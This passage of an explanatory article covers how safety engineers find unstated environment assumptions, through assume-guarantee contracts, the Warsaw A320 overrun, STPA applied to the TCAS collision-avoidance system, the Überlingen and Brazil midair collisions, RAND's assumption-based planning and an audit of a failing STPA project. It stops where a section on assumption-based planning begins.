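# Finding Unstated Environment Assumptions Through Hazard Analysis

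## Environment assumptions and why many are never written down

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Its results, like all safety claims, depend on the world around the system. For example, a bridge is safe for lorries below a certain weight. An *environment assumption* is a condition outside a system that must hold for a safety claim about the system to be true. Engineers write some of these assumptions into specifications and manuals but leave many others unwritten, and some of those are discovered only after an accident.

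"Environment" here has the broad meaning that the software engineer Michael Jackson gives it in *The meaning of requirements* (1997): the part of the world that a machine interacts with, and in which people observe and judge the machine's effects. For flight software, the environment includes the pilot, the atmosphere and the runway. It also includes the aircraft's own engines and landing gear, because the software's developers have to accept those as given. The boundary of the environment therefore depends on whose work is under discussion.

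### Contracts and what they leave open

Computer scientists write a guarantee together with its conditions as an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair (A, G) which states that the system delivers guarantee G in every environment that satisfies assumption A. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) presents such contracts as a way to divide responsibility among the firms in a supply chain, and *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) sets out a general mathematical theory of them.

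Let M be the set of behaviors the system can take part in, and let A and G be the sets of behaviors that satisfy the assumption and the guarantee. The system meets its contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G

A system satisfies the contract (A, G) if every behavior that is possible for the system and consistent with the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee G. Behavior outside A therefore cannot violate the contract. Suppose a lift's contract assumes a load below 600 kilograms. With 700 kilograms aboard, the lift could stop, drop or catch fire and still meet its contract, so even a correct proof that it satisfies (A, G) does not rule out a fall.

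This arrangement is fair between two firms because one is responsible for G and the other for A. It works less well when A concerns rain or drivers' habits, because nobody is responsible for those.

Jackson and Pamela Zave, working in the 1990s on how to state what software is for, arrived at a form that shows more clearly where such a condition can go missing. Zave has since written that for requirements the environment is "the only thing" that matters. Their form is

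W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows logically from what stands on its left. R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification, which says how the machine responds to the signals it can receive. W is a set of statements about the world that are supposed to be true whatever the machine does. (Jackson writes E for W, and other authors write D.)

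A level crossing is a simple example. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of university course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), R is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. S has the machine start lowering the gate when an approaching train is 200 meters away. R does not follow from S alone, but it does once W includes the assumptions that the gate comes down within 10 seconds and that trains approach at less than 20 meters per second. The slides also include the question of whether cars already on the tracks have time to get clear. R does not mention cars, so it can be proved even if a train could still hit one.

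Unstated environment assumptions are premises missing from W. Jackson insists that R must follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so W should contain every fact about the world that the argument uses. In practice, people do part of the reasoning in their heads, where they use premises that everyone accepts and nobody writes down. An engineer can also eliminate the need for W by writing the requirement in terms of sensor signals from the start. "Enable the device when the sensor is on" needs no premise about what the sensor's signal means, so nobody examines one.

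Writing W out in full does not make it true. We can use logic to check that R follows from W and S, but we have to study the world to check W itself. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, Axel van Lamsweerde warns that correct derivations from wrong or unrealistic premises can be fatal. He also distinguishes kinds of statements in W that deserve different amounts of trust. Some are natural laws, some are hypotheses that usually hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 °C, and some are expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator.

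### Warsaw, 1993

On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people.

An airliner stops mainly by using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, and thrust reversers direct engine thrust forward. Spoilers or reversers that deploy in flight can cause a crash, so the A320's computers kept both locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers could extend when weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs, or when the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only when there was weight on both legs. Pilots could not override either lock.

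For the spoilers, the argument behind this design looks like this:

- **R:** The ground spoilers can extend if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.
- **S:** The computers let the spoilers extend if and only if they receive a weight signal from both main legs, or a signal from both sets of main wheels that they are turning faster than 72 knots.
- **W1:** The signals match the actual state of the legs and wheels.
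- **W2:** The aircraft is on the runway if and only if weight is compressing both main legs, or both sets of main wheels are turning faster than 72 knots.

R follows by substitution, because S relates the spoilers to the signals, W1 relates the signals to the legs and wheels, and W2 relates the legs and wheels to the runway. At Warsaw the computers satisfied S and the sensors behaved as W1 describes, but W2 was false for nine seconds.

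The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and had added 20 knots to their speed, as the airline's manual advised. They also banked to the right against the crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 meters past the start of the runway. The left leg registered contact nine seconds and 755 meters later, and until then neither the spoilers nor the reversers could deploy. The wheel brakes, which also depended on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after that. When the left leg registered contact, 1,275 meters of runway remained, which was too little to stop on the wet surface, and the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots.

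The "or" in W2 looks like a safeguard, since either signal is enough, but one cause removed both. Part of that cause was the extra speed, a precaution that the manual recommended. According to an account on the University of Bielefeld's website, the extra speed kept the wings lifting, so the landing gear carried very little load. On a flooded runway, lightly loaded tires ride up on a film of water instead of gripping, and these never spun up to the required speed.

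W2 combines two assumptions. The first is that if the legs are loaded or the wheels are turning fast, the aircraft is on the runway. This assumption protects against spoilers deploying in flight, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The second is that whenever the aircraft is on the runway, its legs are loaded or its wheels are turning fast. The pilots were depending on this assumption, and it failed. A designer focused on preventing deployment in the air could easily check the first and take the second for granted, though no published evidence cited here shows that Airbus's designers did so.

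Textbooks tell a simpler story. In the version that Godfrey and colleagues teach, the reversers depend on pulses from the wheels, and the false premise is that an aircraft is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning. The A320's reversers depended on weight, so this version places the error at the wrong sensor, although the error has the same logical form. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from such a premise. That caution is right, because investigators put the cause in the crew's decisions, above all in continuing with a fast landing, far down the runway and with a strong tailwind, when they could still have climbed away. The investigators listed the braking logic among the aggravating factors.

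### Two losses in which no component failed

Many older methods of hazard analysis start with the parts that might break and trace what would follow. In their handbook for a newer method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) collect cases that this approach does not explain, because every part did what it was designed to do.

The Mars Polar Lander used engines to slow its final descent. Its software had to shut them down at landing, which it detected through very sensitive sensors in the legs. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, well above the ground. Engineers expected this noise, but it was not in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest it was left out because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The software engineers then decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. In Leveson and Thomas's account, the software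 registered the noise as a landing and cut the engines 40 meters above the surface.

The false assumption in W was that a leg sensor gives a signal only when the spacecraft has landed. This did no harm while the software started late, but a change to the software's timetable, made for a reason unrelated to landing, made the whole mission depend on it. A list of assumptions that was adequate for the first design could have left this one out, and would then have been inadequate for the second.

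In the other, milder case, a rental company in coastal Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. People there travel between islands by car ferry, and every parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off. The device therefore disabled the rental cars on board, nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device's designers had assumed, in effect, that any car moving with its engine off was being stolen. Neither the device nor the ferry was defective, and testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

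An assumption can persist even after a well-known accident exposes it. Leveson and Thomas also describe a Tupolev airliner that touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, 19 years after the Warsaw accident. The weight switches did not register the touchdown, so the reversers stayed locked. The pilots, expecting the reversers to deploy as usual, applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

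### Explicit and implicit assumptions

The most useful account of why assumptions go unwritten comes from military planning. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report by the research organization RAND for the US Army, define an assumption as an assertion about the future on which an organization's plans or current operations rest. They deliberately leave out whether it is true, because people will defend as fact what others see as judgment. They then divide assumptions into explicit and implicit ones, with two kinds of each:

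| Kind | How it arises | Example from Army planning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, directed | A higher authority tells the planners to assume it | NATO will exist in 15 years |
| Explicit, elected | The planners choose it and state it | No major nuclear exchange will occur in the planning period |
| Implicit, unrecognized | The plan depends on it and the planners have not noticed | US long-range weapons will at least match any enemy's |
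| Implicit, suppressed | The planners know of it and leave it out | The Army will still be a separate service in 15 years |

Both implicit examples come from one Army document, a concept for how the service would fight in the future. The RAND team found 23 assumptions underlying it, eight of them implicit.

People leave an *unrecognized* assumption unwritten because they don't realize they are assuming anything. Dewar and colleagues describe judgments that have "ossified" into facts in an organization's thinking. Their examples, which people noticed only in retrospect, include the beliefs that the top of a salt shaker is always screwed on and that the enemy cannot come by a certain route. Asking people to list their assumptions will not uncover the unrecognized ones.

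Jackson's work adds two reasons other than inattention. The first is that the physical world has no fixed list of relevant facts. Any general statement about it may have unlimited exceptions, so whoever writes W can list only some of them, and will naturally list the ones that come to mind. The second is the division of labor. Much of a good specification's value is that it lets programmers work without thinking about the environment at all, but this also means that the people who later change the software may never have seen the premises that made it safe. The early start on the Mars Polar Lander fits that pattern.

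A *suppressed* assumption stays unwritten because writing it down has unwelcome consequences. Dewar and colleagues discuss this under politics, by which they mean the ordinary give and take of institutions. They do not say exactly why the Army did not write down the assumption of its own survival, but a likely reason is that listing its separate existence as an assumption invites someone to ask whether it should continue. A supplier might be just as reluctant to write that its product is safe only if overworked operators read every warning. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether such assumptions should become public, but they advise planners to review them from time to time, in private if necessary.

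The two kinds of implicit assumption need different remedies. Finding an unrecognized assumption takes a procedure that brings up what nobody thought to mention, while finding a suppressed one takes a setting in which people can safely mention it. Three procedures, developed largely independently, go some way toward meeting these needs. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is a hazard analysis method that looks for ways in which the control of a system can be unsafe, including ways that involve no broken part. Assumption-based planning (ABP), RAND's method, starts with the actions an organization plans to take and works backward to what the world must be like for those actions to make sense. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context, and it records assumptions in writing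 so that critics can challenge them.

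## Finding assumptions by analyzing how control can fail

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson (2011) sets out in *Engineering a Safer World*. Most older theories describe an accident as a chain of failures, but STAMP describes it as a failure of control, meaning that somebody or something was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and failed to do so.

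A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a *process model*, which is its internal picture of the thing it controls. A thermostat's goal is the set temperature. It acts by switching a heater and observes through a thermometer. Its process model is little more than the current temperature and a rule about how the heater changes it. Pilots, managers and regulators also have process models, which engineers usually call mental models. Any of these four elements can look sound in the design but fail because the designers assumed something false about the world. Examining how each element could fail in this way is therefore a way to find the designers' assumptions.

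Most commercial aircraft must carry TCAS II, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, as a backup to air traffic control. It sends radio signals to *transponders*, the radios on nearby aircraft that reply with an identity and usually an altitude, and uses the replies to work out which aircraft might collide with its own. A *traffic advisory* shows the pilots where a possible threat is. A *resolution advisory* gives them a vertical instruction for avoiding it, such as "climb", "descend" or "do not descend".

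*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) uses TCAS to show how engineers can extract safety assumptions from a design. The material comes from a TCAS specification that Leveson wrote. Her book explains that she wrote it as an experiment, after she and her students had modeled the system to help with its certification. The example shows how the method works on a finished design, but it cannot show that an analyst starting from nothing would have found the same assumptions.

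### Losses, hazards and the system boundary

The people with a stake in the system first say which outcomes they cannot accept. For TCAS the obvious loss is a midair collision. Leveson adds collision with the ground, since a device that tells pilots to descend could also send them into a hillside. The analyst then draws a boundary around the system and lists the states of that system that could lead to a loss. Leveson gives six hazards for TCAS:

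- **H1:** TCAS causes or contributes to a near midair collision, meaning that two controlled aircraft come closer than the minimum separation.
- **H2:** TCAS causes or contributes to an aircraft coming too close to terrain or a fixed structure.
- **H3:** TCAS causes or contributes to a pilot losing control of the aircraft.
- **H4:** TCAS interferes with other safety equipment on board, such as the ground-proximity warning.
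- **H5:** TCAS interferes with the ground-based air traffic control system, for example with its radar or radio.
- **H6:** TCAS interferes with a safety-related instruction from air traffic control, such as one to avoid bad weather.

Whether two aircraft that come too close collide depends on visibility, the pilots' alertness and luck. The designers of TCAS control none of these, but they do have some control over separation. Leveson therefore draws the system boundary at separation, defines the hazard as loss of separation, and treats the other factors as part of the environment.

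The definition of a hazard then requires the analyst to assume the worst case for that environment. Suppose a designer removed H1 from the list because pilots usually see each other in time. The safety of the design would depend on clear air and watchful pilots, but nobody would have written that down. Because the definition includes the worst case, the designer has to keep H1 and deal with it. If the design can't handle H1 without clear air, the designer records clear air as an assumption.

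The environment can also get worse after the analysis. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant built far from any town. A toxic leak there might harm nobody at first, but people tend to move closer to such plants for the jobs or the cheap land. An analyst who judged the leak harmless when the plant opened would have been assuming that the land around it would stay empty. Probability estimates are a poor substitute for considering the worst case when the technology is new. According to Leveson, the Boeing 787's batteries were expected to fail once in 10 million flight hours, but two failed in the first 52,000.

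Without a limit, the worst-case rule would make everything a hazard, because any aircraft in flight can crash if conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas therefore require a hazard to be a state that the system never needs to enter to do its job. The word has a different meaning elsewhere in aviation. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency, gives both the STPA definition and the agency's own, under which an object such as a mountain can be a hazard. In STPA, the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to the mountain.

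This first step starts from the stakeholders' losses and a choice of system boundary. It produces a list of hazards, and negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "TCAS must not interfere with the ground-based system." The step exposes the large assumptions about what exists outside the system. For example, hazards H5 and H6 presuppose that there is a ground-based control system, and Leveson points out that this could change.

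The wording of a hazard can also hide an assumption. H1 includes only *controlled* aircraft, yet one of the stated goals of TCAS is to detect collisions in airspace that air traffic control radar does not cover. Taken literally, H1 leaves out a near miss with an aircraft that no controller is handling. No tool generates the list of hazards or catches such gaps. Leveson writes that the list depends on expertise and judgment, and that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only one that the stakeholders agree on. Everything later in the analysis traces back to this list, so if nobody names a loss, the analysis also misses the assumptions tied to it. The later steps can reveal some gaps, because an analyst who finds a plainly dangerous command that fits none of the hazards has probably found a missing one.

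### The control structure

The analyst next draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands go down and feedback goes up. In slightly simplified form, Leveson's structure for TCAS has these controllers:

| Controller | What it sends down | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Worldwide policies and procedures for using TCAS | Whether each country is carrying them out |
| Airline management | TCAS procedures and training for pilots | How pilots actually perform |
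| Air traffic control management | Procedures and training for controllers | How controllers actually perform |
| Air traffic controller | Instructions to pilots by radio | Radar data and pilots' radio reports |
| TCAS | Advisories to the pilot | Positions and altitudes of its own and other aircraft |
| Pilot | Maneuvers to the aircraft, operating mode to TCAS | Displays, aural alerts and radio instructions |

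This step uses the hazards and constraints to produce the diagram and a list of each controller's responsibilities. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow in the diagram does not guarantee obedience. For example, an arrow from an air traffic controller to a pilot means only that a radio channel exists. The controller may say nothing, the radio may fail, or the pilot may do something else. For every arrow, people tend to make assumptions without noticing about whether the information arrives, whether it is true, and when it arrives.

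The TCAS diagram also shows three controllers that influence how a pilot responds to a threat: TCAS itself, the air traffic controller and the airline. When engineers designed TCAS, they had no practical way to send its advisories to the ground automatically, so they settled on a protocol in which the pilot follows a resolution advisory at once while the co-pilot reports it to the controller by radio. This protocol depends on conditions outside TCAS. The co-pilot must have time to speak, the controller must hear the report and stop giving contrary instructions, and the airline must have taught its crews to put TCAS first.

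In Leveson's list of responsibilities, the pilot must carry out TCAS escape maneuvers and follow instructions from air traffic control. A pilot can usually do both, but somebody has to decide what the pilot should do when the two conflict, and make sure every pilot knows the decision.

ICAO's guidance notes that STPA comes from engineering and may not precisely capture how front-line workers adapt to conditions as they arise. For example, the diagram will show a night shift's own way of working only if someone from that shift describes it.

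### Unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the resolution advisory, they are:

| Type | Unsafe control action by TCAS |
|---|---|
| Missing | Two aircraft are on a near-collision course and TCAS gives no advisory that avoids it |
| Wrong | Two aircraft are close and TCAS gives an advisory that reduces their vertical separation |
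| Mistimed | Two aircraft are on a near-collision course and TCAS gives its advisory too late |
| Wrong duration | TCAS withdraws its advisory before the danger has passed |

All four lead to H1. The analyst uses the control structure to make a table like this one for every controller, including people. A pilot, for example, could maneuver too late, stop a climb too soon, or cause a near collision that would not otherwise have happened. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but that claim covers only the kinds of command. The analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which a command becomes dangerous.

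This step exposes assumptions by making the analyst specify those circumstances, which the handbook calls the *context*. An advisory to descend is harmless over the sea but dangerous above a mountain, so a designer who never considers mountains has implicitly assumed there are none below the aircraft. Deciding what "too late" means exposes more assumptions, because it depends on how fast the aircraft are closing, how quickly pilots react and how fast the aircraft can climb. The TCAS specification forbids reversing an advisory when four seconds or less remain before the aircraft are closest, because the pilot would not have time to respond. That limit depends on an assumption about how quickly pilots react.

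The worst-case rule applies here too. Leveson and Thomas do not let an analyst delete the missing advisory from the table on the grounds that the air traffic controller will separate the aircraft anyway. Backups can fail or prove inadequate, and engineers would want TCAS to give the advisory whether or not a backup exists. Deleting the entry would also make the safety argument depend on an unstated assumption that the controller is alert.

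### Loss scenarios and the process model

The last step asks for causes. Its input is the list of unsafe control actions, and its output is a set of *loss scenarios*, each an account of how things could go wrong. Take the missing advisory: two aircraft are on a near-collision course and TCAS says nothing. Working backward with the limits that Leveson records for TCAS gives scenarios such as these:

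1. The other aircraft has no transponder, or has one that is not working. It sends no replies, so as far as TCAS can tell, the sky ahead is empty.
2. The other aircraft reports a wrong altitude, or the altimeter of the TCAS aircraft is wrong. TCAS calculates that the two will pass at a safe vertical distance.
3. The pilot has switched TCAS to a mode that shows traffic but gives no resolution advisories, and has forgotten to switch it back.
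4. The pilot runs the self-test in flight, which stops TCAS from working for up to 20 seconds.
5. The pilot turns TCAS on in the middle of a conflict, when it will not issue an advisory.

Analysts also have to consider how a correct command can fail to have its intended effect. TCAS might give the right advisory to an aircraft that cannot climb steeply enough to follow it. The pilot might obey the air traffic controller instead. Or the other aircraft might maneuver into the escape path TCAS had chosen.

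In the first two scenarios, every computer does what its designers intended, but the process model of TCAS differs from the world. Leveson writes that accidents, especially those in which no part breaks, most often come from this kind of mismatch. Looking for such mismatches should reveal hidden assumptions, because a controller has no direct access to the state of the world and needs some rule for inferring it from signals. The Warsaw aircraft had such a rule for telling whether it was on the runway. Part of the rule for TCAS is that if no transponder replies, no aircraft is there. Such rules are environment assumptions built into the machinery, and because they are right nearly all the time, people have little reason to state them.

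In STPA, the analyst records two states: the true state of the world, which is part of the unsafe control action (an aircraft is approaching), and the state in the process model, which is part of the scenario (no aircraft). The assumption is whatever would have kept the two in agreement. The handbook lists four ways they can come to differ: the feedback is wrong, the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, the feedback arrives late or never, or the designers provided none. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an automatic brake fails to act on landing because its process model still has the aircraft in the air, as happened with the spoilers and reversers at Warsaw.

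Leveson gives a missile-defense example in which this step exposes an assumption before an accident. An interceptor system could send a command enabling launch only while it was tracking at least one active target. The software had three criteria for declaring a target inactive, and operators could switch off any of them. The designers had assumed that at least one would stay on and had not considered what would happen if an operator switched off all three. No target would then ever become inactive, and an operator's mistaken entry could enable a launch with no target in the sky. Leveson reports that STPA of the real missile-defense system found several previously unknown ways to launch by accident, and that the results influenced what engineers fixed before deployment.

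### From scenarios to written assumptions

A scenario becomes an assumption when the designers cannot remove its cause themselves. TCAS cannot make other aircraft carry transponders, so its specification has to say that they do. The written list is what remains of the worst case after the design has done what it can. Leveson's seven assumptions about the environment of TCAS are:

| | Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
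|---|---|---|
| EA1 | Aircraft can communicate with each other reliably | Two TCAS units may fail to coordinate and choose incompatible maneuvers |
| EA2 | The aircraft with TCAS carries a Mode S transponder, an advanced type | TCAS lacks functions that it needs |
| EA3 | All aircraft have operating transponders | TCAS neither shows the other aircraft nor warns of it |
| EA4 | All aircraft have legal identification numbers | TCAS may not be able to tell aircraft apart |
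| EA5 | Other aircraft report altitude to within 100 feet | TCAS misjudges the vertical gap |
| EA6 | The aircraft's own altitude equipment meets a named industry standard | TCAS misjudges the gap from its own side |
| EA7 | A threatening aircraft will not maneuver abruptly in a way that defeats the escape maneuver | The aircraft may still collide after TCAS gives a good advisory |

Different people are responsible for making these assumptions hold. National authorities issue identification numbers, so EA4 needs international agreement. Airspace rules can require transponders, but somebody has to enforce the rules. EA7 depends on pilots and controllers, and Leveson notes that unmanned aircraft could violate it.

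Two further assumptions lie behind numbers in the requirements. TCAS must protect any two aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. The specification says where these figures come from: commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots and climb or descend under control at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and two of them meeting head-on double both. Closing speed matters because TCAS decides when to warn by estimating the seconds left until the aircraft are closest, a quantity called tau:

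tau = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,200 knots would meet in 30 seconds. If future airliners closed at 1,800 knots, they would meet in 20 seconds, and TCAS would have to detect them farther out to give the same warning time.

The other number is traffic density. TCAS must work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 within a radius of 5 nautical miles (0.3 × π × 5² ≈ 24). The specification states the assumption that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. This assumption is unusually well written because it includes an expiry date, which was 2010 if the 20 years are counted from 1990.

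The two numbers also affect each other. To avoid interfering with air traffic control, TCAS units within about 30 nautical miles of one another have to transmit less often and at lower power as their number grows. Lower power generally shortens their range, which leaves less warning of a fast aircraft. An engineer who checked the closing speed and the density separately could find each acceptable and miss a problem with the combination.

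Fixing a scenario often creates a new assumption. A resolution advisory could distract pilots during takeoff, so the designers let pilots switch resolution advisories off. This is safe only if pilots do so at the right times, so the specification includes the assumption that they will switch advisories off only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways, where aircraft come close to each other on purpose. Each safeguard is a new part of the system, so the analysis has to cover it too.

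### Six classes, and links from assumptions to design

All seven EA assumptions concern equipment and behavior around TCAS in flight. Leveson's full scheme is wider. It has six classes of safety-critical assumption:

1. **Hazards and their causes.** The analysts have found the hazards and the paths that lead to them, and no new ones have appeared.
2. **Controls.** The safeguards are effective. A chemical plant's flare tower, for instance, can burn off the largest possible release of gas, until somebody enlarges the plant.
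3. **Operation and environment.** People will use the system as its designers expected, in the surroundings they expected. At Bhopal in India, where a chemical plant released toxic gas in 1984, the designers expected refrigeration to keep a reactive chemical cool, and the operators had turned it off.
4. **Development.** The engineering process works as its managers believe. A Titan rocket and its satellite were lost to a typing error in a data file because each group of developers thought that another was testing with the real file.
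5. **Organization and society.** The control structure operates as drawn, with managers, regulators and trainers doing their parts.
6. **Risk judgments.** Earlier verdicts about how severe or how plausible a failure is remain true.

Training departments and regulators are outside the TCAS box, so much of the fifth class consists of environment assumptions. A team that thinks of the environment only as weather, traffic and other machines will concentrate on the third class instead. Which assumptions in the fifth class an analyst finds depends heavily on how far up the control structure goes, since a diagram that stopped at the pilot would leave out the airline.

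An assumption in a separate file is easy to forget. Leveson's remedy is the *intent specification*, which organizes a system's documents to record the reason for each design decision. It has seven levels, including the system's goals and constraints, its design principles, the required behavior of each component, the physical design and the records of operation. Links connect the levels to each other and to the hazard analysis.

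The 1,200-knot figure illustrates how an engineer would use the record. Suppose a manufacturer proposes a faster airliner. The engineer finds the assumption that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, attached to the requirement it supports. That requirement links to a design principle about the size of the protected space around each aircraft, which trades earlier warnings against false alarms. Further links lead to the logic that implements the principle and the software that runs that logic, giving the engineer a list of what to recheck. Without such a record, Leveson writes, numbers become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them.

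Links also reveal assumptions deep in the design. When another aircraft is climbing or descending toward the altitude of the TCAS aircraft, an advisory might require the two to cross paths vertically, which is risky. TCAS therefore delays such an advisory while the other aircraft is still more than 600 feet away vertically. The recorded reason is that in most cases the other pilot will already have begun to level off by then. The algorithm thus depends on an assumption about how other pilots behave, and a programmer reading only the code would see the number 600 but not the assumption behind it.

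There is little evidence on how much intent specifications help. Leveson's specification for TCAS shows that a person who knows a complex system well can write one, but not that a company under deadline will keep the links up to date or that engineers who have such specifications cause fewer accidents. Writing it also revealed how vague some requirements had been. For example, reversals of an advisory must be "extremely rare," but Leveson found no definition of that phrase in any TCAS document available to her.

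### Two collisions

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at night over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both carried TCAS, and the two units coordinated correctly, issuing a climb instruction to the Tupolev's crew and a descent instruction to the Boeing's. But the air traffic controller, in Switzerland, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

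Of the seven EA assumptions, only EA7 comes close to covering this case. The Tupolev was the threatening aircraft for the Boeing, and its descent made the Boeing's escape maneuver fail. But EA7 rules out only an *abrupt* maneuver, and a descent on a controller's instructions is an ordinary one. On a strict reading, all seven assumptions could have held that night. The list omits the condition that mattered, which is that pilots follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it.

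Leveson identifies three assumptions about how the control structure would operate, all of them false on the night of the collision. Two controllers were supposed to be on duty, but for some time only one had worked at night. Pilots were supposed to follow TCAS in a conflict, but nobody had ever checked whether they did. Airlines were supposed to train pilots to follow it, but this airline had not done so for a long time. Leveson adds another cause. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's audible collision alert without his knowledge, so his process model still included a warning that could no longer sound.

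All of these belong to the fifth class, and a list confined to the surroundings of the TCAS box would have omitted them. An analyst who went through the pilot's unsafe control actions could have found them, because "the pilot causes a near collision that would not otherwise have happened" leads fairly directly to the question of conflicting orders. It is uncertain how much credit STPA deserves for this, because Leveson wrote both accounts years after the collision, when everyone knew which arrow in the diagram to look at. The accounts do show that STPA can represent the assumptions that failed, which a list of component failures could not.

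The collision in Brazil on September 29, 2006, is easier to match to the list. A Gol Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet were flying toward each other over the Amazon at the same altitude, 37,000 feet. The business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting almost an hour earlier, and its crew had not noticed. Neither aircraft's TCAS gave a warning. All 154 people on the Boeing died, but the business jet managed to land.

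EA3, that all aircraft have operating transponders, was false. The specification states, as a known limitation, that TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is not working. EA2 was literally true, since the business jet did *carry* a transponder. So an assumption can be listed and correctly worded, with its consequences stated, and people can still die when it fails. EA3 can become false in mid-flight, so relying on it means relying on a pilot or controller to notice when it does, and the list includes no assumption that they will.

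The Brazilian collision also casts doubt on a more basic assumption, that air traffic control and TCAS will not fail from the same cause. TCAS was meant to be an independent backup to air traffic control, but one of its design constraints was to use the transponders that aircraft already carried for air traffic control, because airlines would not accept much new hardware. Basic radar generally gives controllers an aircraft's direction and distance, but they depend on the transponder for its altitude. When the business jet's transponder stopped transmitting, the TCAS backup and the controllers' reliable altitude data were lost at the same moment. The assumption is not among EA1 to EA7, although Leveson's specification records both the goal of independence and the shared transponder. An analyst would have had to compare those two entries to find it.

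### How an analysis goes wrong, and how an auditor can tell

Many STPAs fail in more ordinary ways. Leveson and Thomas list common mistakes, several of which hide assumptions. One is to list a component failure, such as "brake failure," as a hazard. The analyst then traces that failure and misses the cases in which the brakes work but the aircraft does not stop. Another is to include a controller's false belief in an unsafe control action. "The brake controller brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" already contains a cause, so an analyst who starts from it will not look for others. The correct entry gives the actual condition, "during a normal takeoff," and leaves the causes to the scenarios.

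Scenarios can also be too brief. An analyst in a hurry may list only "sensor failure," "delay" and "loss of power." That list omits cases where a sensor works correctly but gives a misleading reading, as when a wheel-speed sensor reports zero because the wheels have locked while the aircraft is still moving. Leveson and Thomas want each scenario to explain how the cause leads, through the process model and the command, to the hazard.

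In March 2025 SAE, an engineering standards body, published J3307, a formal standard that auditors can check an STPA against. It sets out the steps, tasks and deliverables of an STPA for any industry. In their MIT workshop slides, *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) explain that government bodies and large companies had begun to require STPA, and that contracts needed a standard to refer to when a supplier claimed to have done one.

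Thomas and Young used the standard to audit a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system and was disappointing its sponsors. They reviewed its diagrams, tables and scenarios, interviewed the people involved and scored 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). The result was:

| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
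| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The project had used STPA's vocabulary without doing most of the work the method requires. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews and quality control. The engineers were talented and well educated. In the successful pattern they describe, a team gets two to five days of teaching and then does its first project with a facilitator. The US Air Force completed its first project this way in one to two weeks before test-flying an aircraft under AI control.

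The score looks worse than it should because the team could not have followed a standard that did not exist until March 2025, as noted in the slides. The diagnosis also deserves some caution because Thomas helped to develop STPA, and the audit is presented in the slides as an answer to people who might otherwise have concluded that "STPA doesn't work." One failing project with no comparison group is not enough to tell whether the fault lay with the team or with a method that is hard to carry out well. Either way, if talented engineers can work on an STPA for years and leave out most of it, sponsors have reason to worry about the next one.

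The most useful check for someone auditing the assumptions is to trace a few entries from start to finish. Each scenario should lead to an unsafe control action, then to a hazard and a loss. Each piece of feedback in the diagram should have scenarios in which it is wrong, late or missing. Boxes marked "not applicable" should have a reason beside them. Every assumption should be listed with the design decision that depends on it and the people who can keep it true.

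An analysis could pass all of these checks and still not match the real system. On paper, the Swiss control center had two controllers on duty at night, but in practice there was only one. An auditor comparing documents would have found nothing wrong. To learn about the difference, the auditor would have had to visit during a night shift or talk to someone who worked nights.

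## Finding assumptions by reading a plan

A plan to roster one air traffic controller at night makes sense only if nights are quiet enough for one person. An STPA analyst could find that condition by starting from a collision and working back through the control structure. In assumption-based planning (ABP), the analyst instead starts from a choice that somebody has made and asks what the world must be like for that choice to be right.

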